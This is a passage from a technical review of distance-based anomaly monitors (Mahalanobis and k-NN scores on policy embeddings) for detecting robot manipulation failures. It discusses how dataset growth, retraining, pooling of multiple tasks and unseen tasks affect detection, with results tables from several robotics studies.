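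The most common failure in Cowling's experiments was that the arm never left its rest pose. This ended 96% of rollouts for a diffusion policy trained on the original recordings and 47% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. Cowling didn't compute embedding distances, but every demonstration starts at or near the rest pose, so a pooled distance score would probably rate a frozen arm as very normal. Each new demonstration adds more frames of that pose and makes it look even more normal. Cutting the idle start from each recording raised the diffusion policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, but the arm would still begin every demonstration near that pose. A timer or an index by elapsed time would catch this failure at any dataset size.

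### Poor demonstrations accumulate

Larger datasets contain more mistakes, even if the share of bad demonstrations stays the same. Suppose the operator lets the cup slip and then rescues it in 1% of demonstrations, and the monitor uses $k = 5$, counting at most one neighbour from each demonstration. The chance that at least five demonstrations contain a slip is almost zero with 50 demonstrations, 56% with 500, and nearly 100% with 5,000. Once five do, a new slip that resembles the recorded ones looks normal. Raising $k$ in proportion to the size of the dataset also solves this problem, because the slips stay at 1% of the demonstrations.

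*Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), a study of detecting AI-generated images, tested $k$ = 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Accuracy was stable from $k = 10$ to $k = 50$ but poor at $k = 1$, because some fake images lay close to an outlier among the stored embeddings. This supports using a $k$ above 1, but it does not show how large $k$ must be when outliers come in groups, as they do in robot recordings.

Another option is to filter the demonstrations before storing them. Agia built a simple filter as a baseline for a method that selects training data. The filter scores a demonstration by how close its embeddings are, on average, to those of successful rollouts, using Euclidean distance for the policy's encoder and cosine distance for a general-purpose image network. The same filter could clean a reference set, but it favours whatever the current policy already does well, so it might discard a rare but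 correct way of doing the task. A person should probably look at the rejected demonstrations before deleting them.

### A new encoder after each retraining

Retraining the policy changes the coordinates in which the monitor measures distance. For example, one layer's activations could double while the next layer's weights halve. The policy's actions would be identical, but every Euclidean k-NN distance would double. A refitted Mahalanobis score would stay the same, apart from the effect of the regularisation constant. Real retraining changes much more than the scale, so the old embeddings and thresholds can't be used with the new encoder.

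After retraining a policy, the engineer can run the camera images from old calibration rollouts through the new encoder, but those rollouts still record how the old policy behaved. Cowling found that behaviour can differ a lot even between training runs on identical data. Four copies of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so an offline check would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. New calibration rollouts are therefore advisable after every retraining.

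Successful rollouts become easier to collect as the policy improves. ACT succeeded in 1 of Cowling's 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. A conformal threshold needs 19 successes for a 5% false alarm rate, which would take about 760 attempts at the first success rate and 21 at the second.

Cowling's policies fitted the 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, and the gap between their performance on training and held-out demonstrations narrowed as the dataset grew. If the embeddings follow the same pattern, a policy trained on few demonstrations clusters its own training frames unusually tightly, and new normal frames lie further away. This would add to the score inflation from estimating the covariance, and only rollouts or held-out demonstrations could reveal it.

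### The operator-takeover study

The most direct robot evidence on dataset size comes from *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, a KTH paper that mainly tests a way of collecting data. An operator watches the policy run, takes control when it is about to fail, steers the robot back to a good state and returns control to the policy. The system stores only the correction and the moments just before it.

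For the distance analysis, a robot arm had 45 seconds to scoop rice from one bowl into another. The team recorded 60 full demonstrations and trained policies on the first 20, the first 40 and all 60. They then collected 20 takeovers from the policy trained on 20 demonstrations, retrained it, and collected 20 more from the retrained policy. This produced two further policies, trained on 40 and 60 recordings. The team tested each policy in ten trials, using the same ten bowl arrangements.

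| Training data | Rice moved, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations | 4.0 ± 4.0 g |
| 40 demonstrations | 19.8 ± 12.9 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 ± 11.0 g |
| 60 demonstrations | 41.0 ± 13.5 g |
| 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 ± 9.4 g |

The embedding has 1,056 numbers, 1,024 from images and 32 from the robot's pose. For each policy, the team ran its training data through its own encoder and fitted a Gaussian to the resulting embeddings with the minimum covariance determinant, the robust method described earlier. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance of trial observations from this Gaussian.

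The policy trained on 20 demonstrations had the highest average distance and performed worst. In the one trial the team examined in detail, which had the peak of about 160 mentioned earlier, its distance also started highest. The two policies trained on 60 demonstrations started near 40 and stayed much lower throughout. Both also had a peak near the end, which the team attributes to the camera shaking when the robot stopped abruptly. A threshold low enough to catch mild failures might have raised a false alarm there.

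Normal embeddings of this size typically score about 32, so a value of 40 is close to ordinary. The peak of 160 is well beyond that, since its square is about 24 times the expected squared score.

Part of the difference between the policies may come from estimation alone. The 60 demonstrations last 869 seconds. If the system recorded ten frames per second, all 60 would contain about 8,700 frames and the first 20 about 2,900. For independent frames, the finite-sample formula gives a typical distance of 35 for the larger set and 41 for the smaller one, even if the robots behaved identically. Correlation between the frames would widen the gap. But estimation alone could hardly account for a rise to 160 in the middle of a trial.

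Among the stronger policies, distance was a poor indicator of skill. The policy with 20 takeovers moved 35.4 g and the one with 40 demonstrations moved 19.8 g, yet their average distances were similar. The two policies with 60 recordings also had similar average distances, although the 8 g difference in what they moved could be due to chance, with only ten trials each. The team concludes that distance is more useful for spotting a robot that is stuck or failing than for predicting how well a policy will do.

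The takeover data also add near-failures to the reference set, because each recording includes the observations just before the operator stepped in, when a monitor should raise an alarm. The robust fit may exclude some of these observations as outliers, but 40 of the 60 recordings in the last dataset are takeovers, so near-failures are not rare. Removing the frames just before each intervention from the reference set, while keeping them for training, would avoid the problem.

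The study can't show how a larger reference set affects the score, because the encoder and the policy's behaviour changed along with it. Lower distances could come from better estimates, wider coverage, an encoder that represents the task more consistently, or a robot that strays less.

### Growing the reference set with a fixed encoder

No published robotics experiment seems to vary the size of the reference set while keeping the encoder, the policy and the test rollouts fixed. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* comes closest. It trains an image encoder once and then freezes it. The policy is a separate network, so retraining it does not change the monitor's embeddings.

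The system began with 50 human demonstrations per task, then went through three deployment rounds of 100 rollouts per task. After each round it recomputed the k-means centres from all the deployment data so far, which extended the region that counts as normal. It also adjusted the threshold, which is a percentile of the distances on validation data, between about the 78th and the 95th. Tasks where people rarely had to intervene got a looser threshold. Even the loosest threshold flags about one normal frame in twenty as anomalous, which is tolerable only because an alarm just prompts a person to watch.

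Over the rounds, the system predicted fewer anomalies and people intervened less, while success with human help stayed above 95%. The policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots. These results show that a monitor can keep working as its reference set grows, but not how much the growth contributed, because the policy, the threshold and a second detector trained on past interventions also changed. The deployment data also include the stretches before each intervention, so unless the program removes them, failures gradually enter the reference data for normal behaviour here too.

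Sun and colleagues subsampled their photographs while keeping the encoder fixed, and the best detection performance was similar with 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data. Every subset still covered all the categories, so the experiment measured the effect of denser sampling but not of broader coverage, which matters more for robots.

The missing robot experiment would take little work and no new robot runs. A team with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations could build reference sets from 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of them, all with the same encoder, and compute the ROC-AUC of each on the same recorded rollouts. The subsets should drop whole demonstrations, since dropping random frames would leave almost every situation represented. Comparing subsets from one operator or layout with mixed subsets of the same size would then separate the effect of covering more situations from the effect of having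 more data for estimation.

### Storage and fitting costs

Nearest-neighbour scores need more storage as the dataset grows. A reference set of 500,000 frames with 2,048 numbers each, at four bytes per number, takes about 4 GB, and ten times as many frames take about 40 GB. Coresets reduce the storage but lose density information. A covariance matrix for the same embedding takes about 17 MB regardless of the number of frames.

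At run time, an exact neighbour search over those 500,000 frames takes about 240 times as many multiplications as one Mahalanobis distance, but a graphics card can still handle it. In Sun and colleagues' test on photographs, searching roughly a million embeddings of 2,048 numbers added about 3 milliseconds per image. Their Mahalanobis score added about 29 milliseconds, probably because it compares each image with a thousand class means. A monitor with a single Gaussian would not have that delay.

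As the dataset grows, the Mahalanobis score needs more computation only during fitting, when the policy has to process every training frame once. Seligmann and colleagues measured about an hour for 100 demonstrations. At that speed, 1,000 demonstrations would take about ten hours on one graphics card, and 10,000 would take about four days. A k-NN score needs the same pass, because it stores the embeddings the pass produces.

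With a frozen encoder, the program can add new demonstrations without reprocessing the old ones. It keeps a count, a running sum of the embeddings and a running sum of their outer products, and recomputes the mean and covariance from these after each addition. Retraining the encoder invalidates those sums, so the whole dataset has to go through the network again. Processing only every fifth frame of each demonstration would cut that time by 80% and should change the estimated covariance very little, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

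## What happens when one policy covers many tasks?

A VLA may use the same network to stack cups and fold towels. If the monitor pools the embeddings of every task in one reference set, it can score a state as normal when the state belongs to no task, or when it belongs to a different task from the one the operator asked for. Fixing one error does not always fix the other, and the fixes differ in how they treat a task that has no reference data.

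### Two tasks on a line

Suppose the embedding is a single number that averages −10 during task A and +10 during task B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each task. The reference set holds 1,000 embeddings from each task, so the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{100+1} \approx 10$. The operator asks for task A, and the monitor scores three states.

| State | Pooled Gaussian | Pooled k-NN, 5th neighbour | Nearer of two Gaussians | Gaussian for task A |
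|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, doing task A | 1.0 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, doing neither task | 0 | 7.2 | 10 | 10 |
| +10, doing task B | 1.0 | under 0.01 | 0 | 20 |

As with the two phases earlier, the pooled Gaussian gives the state in the gap its lowest possible score. The k-NN score and the distance to the nearer of two Gaussians both flag that state easily.

In the last row, the robot does task B correctly after the operator asked for task A. Every score that doesn't use the instruction stays low, and only the Gaussian for the requested task gives a high score. An example is the robot in the mixer task described earlier, which takes the lilac cup instead of the yellow one.

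A one-dimensional example exaggerates how much pooling tasks weakens a single Gaussian's anomaly score. If the embeddings spread out in about the same way around every task mean, pooling $T$ tasks adds variance in at most $T-1$ directions, because $T$ means span no more than that. With 10 tasks and a 1,024-dimensional embedding, the Mahalanobis distance becomes less sensitive in at most 9 directions and is unchanged in the rest. A dropped cup may well shift the embedding in the unchanged directions, where the score can still detect it. A robot drifting from one task towards another is harder to detect because it moves the embedding mostly along the 9 less sensitive directions.

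Some tasks also vary more than others. Suppose that along one direction, embeddings from inserting a peg have a standard deviation of 0.5 and those from wiping a table have a standard deviation of 2, around the same mean. The pooled standard deviation is 1.46. A deviation of 2 during insertion then scores 1.4, but it would score 4 under a Gaussian fitted to insertion alone. A pooled k-NN score has a similar weakness, because the stored wiping embeddings fill the space around the insertion embeddings.

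### Ways to separate the tasks

**Indexing by task** uses only the part of the reference set that matches the instruction. It is easier than indexing by phase because the operator has already named the task, so the monitor has nothing to estimate. However, it needs more data and memory. A covariance matrix for the 6,144-number embedding of Podolinsky and colleagues takes about 151 megabytes, so separate matrices for the 175 training tasks in one of their experiments would take 26 gigabytes. Keeping one mean per task and a single shared covariance avoids this, and the tasks can then serve as the classes that the relative Mahalanobis distance needs. For a k-NN score, indexing by task leaves fewer reference points to search.

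Setting a threshold for each task also requires data from that task. A conformal threshold for a 5% false alarm rate takes 19 successful rollouts per task, or 190 for 10 tasks and 3,325 for 175. Pooling the calibration rollouts across tasks takes far fewer, but the 5% is then an average, so one of ten tasks could have a false alarm rate of 45.5% if the other nine had rates of 0.5%.

**A mixture** of Gaussians needs no task labels and fixes the error at 0, but it still accepts the wrong task.

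**Conditioning on the instruction** means that the embedding itself carries information about what the operator asked for. This can rescue even the pooled Gaussian. Add a second number to the example, −5 when the instruction is task A and +5 when it is task B. Across the pooled data the two numbers now move together, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far the first number is from the value that the second one predicts. With task A requested, the predicted value is −10 and the remaining standard deviation is 1, so

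$$M^2 = \frac{(x+10)^2}{1} + 1,$$

where $x$ is the first number and the final 1 comes from the instruction's own distance from its mean. The three states in the table now score 1, 10 and 20, almost the same as with a separate Gaussian for task A. The same argument works for more tasks as long as no instruction's code is a weighted average of the others, with weights that may be negative.

The k-NN score gains less. When a robot does task B under instruction A, the nearest stored neighbours of its embedding are the ordinary task B embeddings. These differ from it only in the instruction number, so the distance is 10. If the two instruction codes differed by only 0.5, the distance would be 0.5, which could easily be hidden by the normal variation in hundreds of other directions.

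How much a real embedding reflects the instruction depends on the layer it comes from. Podolinsky and colleagues average the activations for the instruction separately from those for the two cameras, so a third of their embedding comes from the instruction. *SAFE* uses the final layer, just before the network turns its activations into actions, where the instruction has an effect only through the earlier computation. This can make wrong-task failures hard to catch, because when the robot does the wrong task by ignoring its instruction, the final layer may hardly reflect that instruction.

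The methods treat a new task, for which the reference set holds nothing, quite differently.

| Method | Robot does another task from the set | Task with no reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Gaussian | Accepted | Depends on where it falls, and a gap between known tasks looks normal |
| Pooled k-NN or mixture | Accepted | High score, unless the task resembles a stored one |
| Index by task | Flagged | No reference to compare with, so the program has to report this or fall back on the pooled set |
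| Instruction in the embedding | Flagged if the instruction has enough weight | High score from the first query, even if the robot succeeds |

The last entry can be extreme for a Mahalanobis score with a tiny regularisation constant, because a new instruction may move the embedding in a direction in which the known instructions never moved it. When the instruction influences the embedding more strongly, the monitor is better at catching a wrong task but performs worse on a new one.

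### When more training tasks hide a failure

The clearest demonstration that a wrong task can look normal comes from a monitor that does not use the policy's embeddings. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, outline the relevant objects in the camera image and sample points from them. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns complicated data into a Gaussian, then processes the movement of those points over 12 time steps, together with the state of the robot's joints and gripper. It learns from successful demonstrations only. Each task has its own centre $\mu_{\text{task}}$ in the Gaussian space. For an input that the flow maps to $z$, the anomaly score is

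$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}} \rVert^2$$

plus a constant and a correction for how much the network stretches space at that point. The core of the score is therefore a distance to the centre of the requested task. The alarm threshold is also separate for each task.

One test uses a task from LIBERO-10 where the robot must put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. In the failed version, the arm heads for the left, front or right compartment instead, a motion that doesn't appear in the original training set. The full model separated normal from abnormal moments with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. A version without task information still reached 0.81, because the motion was unfamiliar regardless of the instruction.

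Zhou and colleagues then added three tasks to the training set: putting the book in the left, front and right compartments. The failures stayed the same, but the motions in them now matched demonstrations of other tasks. The full model's score hardly changed. The version without task information fell to around 0.6, and Xu and colleagues' density model fell from 0.66 to 0.5. The density model could hardly have done better, since its inputs were image features and the robot's state and didn't include the instruction.

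This is a different reason to be careful when growing a dataset from those in the previous section, because the added demonstrations were correct and the only harm came from pooling them. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with Mahalanobis or k-NN scores on a VLA's embeddings, which may carry some of the instruction, so it is unclear how much pooling would hurt those scores.

The task vectors of Zhou and colleagues don't help with new tasks. The program spreads ten vectors evenly over a sphere and assigns one to each instruction. The even spacing keeps tasks well apart but leaves out any information about which tasks are similar. A new instruction would need a new vector, which the flow wasn't trained on.

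### Distance scores on tasks held out of the reference set

*SAFE* has the broadest test of distance scores across tasks. It ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0) on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts per task, and held 3 of the 10 tasks out of the reference data. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot scenes, it ran a reimplementation of π0 on two robots with four tasks each, and held out one task per robot. It repeated both experiments with three random choices of held-out tasks.

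Each distance baseline is a contrastive score that subtracts the distance to stored failures and pools the embeddings of all seen tasks. The trained detectors in the table, a small feedforward network (MLP) and a small recurrent network (LSTM), learned from the same successes and failures. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
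|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.803 / 0.675 |
| Euclidean k-NN | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.809 / 0.696 |
| Cosine k-NN | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.813 / 0.739 |
| PCA with k-means | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.644 / 0.584 |
| Trained LSTM | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.823 / 0.770 |
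| Trained MLP | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.814 / 0.780 |

On seen tasks, the Mahalanobis and k-NN scores nearly match the trained detectors. On unseen tasks they fall behind, and about 70% of the Mahalanobis score's drop comes from SimplerEnv. For the three LIBERO settings alone, the averages on unseen tasks are nearly equal, at 0.75 for cosine k-NN and 0.76 for both trained detectors.

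The SimplerEnv result for the Mahalanobis score is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.32 over the random splits, against 0.12 for cosine k-NN. With a mean of 0.53 and that much spread, at least one split must have scored below 0.4, meaning that failures there looked more normal than successes. The small number of tasks may be one cause. The three seen tasks per robot differ from one another in at most two directions, and a fourth task probably differs from them in other directions, where the fitted variance is small. The distances to the successes and to the failures would then both be very large, and their difference would mostly reflect estimation errors. Cosine distances would be less affected because they can't exceed 2.

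LIBERO rollouts end as soon as the robot succeeds, so a score that just counts time would look perfect at detecting failures. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out failures that happen late.

Every method did worse on a real robot arm. The study ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out 3 of the tasks. The Mahalanobis score fell from 0.76 on seen tasks to 0.54 on unseen ones, Euclidean k-NN from 0.80 to 0.60, and the trained MLP from 0.87 to 0.64. None of these methods would make a useful monitor for a new task.

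How the policies fail may explain some of the differences. On LIBERO, π0-FAST usually fails when its actions become unstable and the arm swings out of the camera's view. This looks much the same in every task, so stored failures help to recognise failures in new tasks. OpenVLA more often freezes or trembles partway through, and its failures form many small clusters. On the real robot, failures and successes overlapped in the plots. A score built only from successes could not use the similarity between failures, so it would probably achieve less than the 0.84 for π0-FAST on unseen tasks.

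ROC-AUC is also a lenient measure for new tasks. If a new task adds the same amount to the scores of its successes and its failures, their ranking and the ROC-AUC for that task don't change, but every rollout may cross a threshold set on old tasks. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones. For its own detectors, the true negative rate was close to the target in two of five settings and below it in the other three. None of the baselines stayed at the target in every setting.

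### Two later comparisons

Park and colleagues also held out 3 of 10 tasks in simulation and 1 of 4 in each of two sets of real tasks. They report balanced accuracy with conformal thresholds, so a badly placed threshold affects their numbers. The distance scores are again contrastive. Each cell gives the result on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

| Setting | Mahalanobis | Cosine k-NN | MLP from *SAFE* | Their own detector |
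|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Real robot, cubes | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Real robot, kitchen | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

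The Mahalanobis score drops from an average of 0.71 on seen tasks to 0.61 on unseen ones, which agrees with *SAFE*. The k-NN score averages 0.65 on both. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it rises from 0.54 on seen tasks to 0.70 on unseen ones.

k-NN's better results on unseen tasks are more likely due to calibration than to k-NN really working better without data for a task. The threshold came from the successes among 35 rollouts for seen tasks and among 105 for unseen tasks. Since π0.5 succeeded on about 40% of VLABench rollouts, that is roughly 14 successes against 42. A threshold set from 14 successes, some of which are also used to estimate the shape of the band, can easily be too high or too low. The unseen tasks may also have been easier to judge.

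Podolinsky and colleagues plot the share of failures caught in time against the false alarm rate. They report the area under that curve for false alarm rates up to 40%, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. An uninformative score gets about 0.2 at best. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, on LIBERO-10, and only GR00T on LIBERO-X, which has more than 200 tasks. Their embedding distances again subtract the distance to failures. Each table cell gives the result for seen tasks, then for unseen tasks.

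| Setting | Mahalanobis | Euclidean k-NN | LSTM from *SAFE* | Their own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.24 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.48 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.47 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.40 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.67 / 0.47 |
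| LIBERO-X, new skills | 0.71 / 0.16 | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.39 |
| Real robot | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.08 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.48 / 0.26 |

The three LIBERO-X rows are ordered by how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In the mildest case, the task is new but the reference data may include very similar ones. In the next, the skill, the kind of object and the spatial relation are all familiar, but their combination is new. In the hardest, a whole skill, such as pushing a button, is missing from the reference data. The Mahalanobis score falls from 0.31 to 0.22 to 0.16 across these cases, while the probe stays between 0.39 and 0.47. The distance scores gradually become less useful, and by the second step they are no better than an uninformative score.

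On the seen tasks, though, the Mahalanobis score is the highest in the table in two of six settings, including 0.86 with π0.5, and the k-NN score does about as well as the trained detectors on LIBERO-X. This agrees with *SAFE*. On unseen tasks, Mahalanobis beats k-NN in five of these six settings, whereas k-NN is slightly ahead in *SAFE*. The two studies use different embeddings, policies and measures, so there is no good reason yet to prefer either distance for new tasks.

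Thresholds were also less reliable on unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their own probe on LIBERO-X using the largest score from each successful rollout, as distance monitors do. The false alarm rate stayed within its target in 57–71% of the runs on seen tasks, but in at most 21% on unseen ones. A distance score would probably do no better, since new tasks affect it more than the probe.

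None of the three studies tested a reference set indexed by task. *SAFE* and Park and colleagues describe pooled sets. The Mahalanobis baseline of Podolinsky and colleagues takes up 302 megabytes, the size of just two covariance matrices, one for successes and one for failures, which suggests that it is pooled too. How much indexing by task would improve detection on seen tasks is therefore unknown.

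### Is an unseen task a failure?

*SAFE* argues against treating novelty as failure. It reports that VLAs succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and, without further training, on 30–60% of attempts at unseen ones. A monitor that raised an alarm in every rollout of a new task would therefore be wrong 30–60% of the time.

Results in *VLA-Scope* also support the argument. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) altered the conditions of ten simulated tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of 1,400 altered rollouts. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with a changed object layout to 77.5% with a changed camera view, and all 70 combinations of task and alteration included both successes and failures. After 60 actions, their predictor had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 using only the type of alteration and 0.85 when it also used the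 robot's actions and activations.

The same study shows that a new task can look fairly familiar. Zhu and colleagues scored the first observation of each rollout by its cosine distance to the nearest of 450 normal starting observations from the nine other tasks. Altered observations usually scored higher than normal ones (ROC-AUC 0.82), even though the normal ones also came from a task missing from the reference set. The ten tasks belong to one family, so this would probably not hold for a robot that goes from moving bowls to folding towels.

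Many robots never get new tasks, which limits how far the objection from *SAFE* applies. A robot on a packing line might have ten instructions, all used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires demonstrations, so every task comes with reference data. A program can check each instruction against the list and reject any that isn't there, which is more reliable than inferring novelty from an embedding. For such a robot, the results on seen tasks are the relevant ones, and the distance scores perform well on those in two of the three studies.

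This reply seems right, but it covers less than it may appear to. The scores in those columns used failure data, which a developer of a packing robot may not have. The lighting, camera and objects can also vary even when the list of tasks is fixed, and the rollouts of Zhu and colleagues were all of tasks that the policy had trained on. Each added task also makes wrong-task failures more important, because it gives the robot another familiar-looking way to do the wrong thing. Indexing by task addresses these failures, provided the monitor receives the instruction the operator intended.

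*SAFE*'s objection is much harder to answer for a VLA that people use on new tasks. The developer could collect reference data for each new task, but this requires successful attempts. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, collecting the 19 successes needed for a conformal threshold takes about 63 attempts, of which about 44 fail. With that many failures, the developer could train a classifier instead, so the distance score loses its main advantage. At a 90% success rate, collecting 19 successes produces only about two failures, too few to train a classifier.
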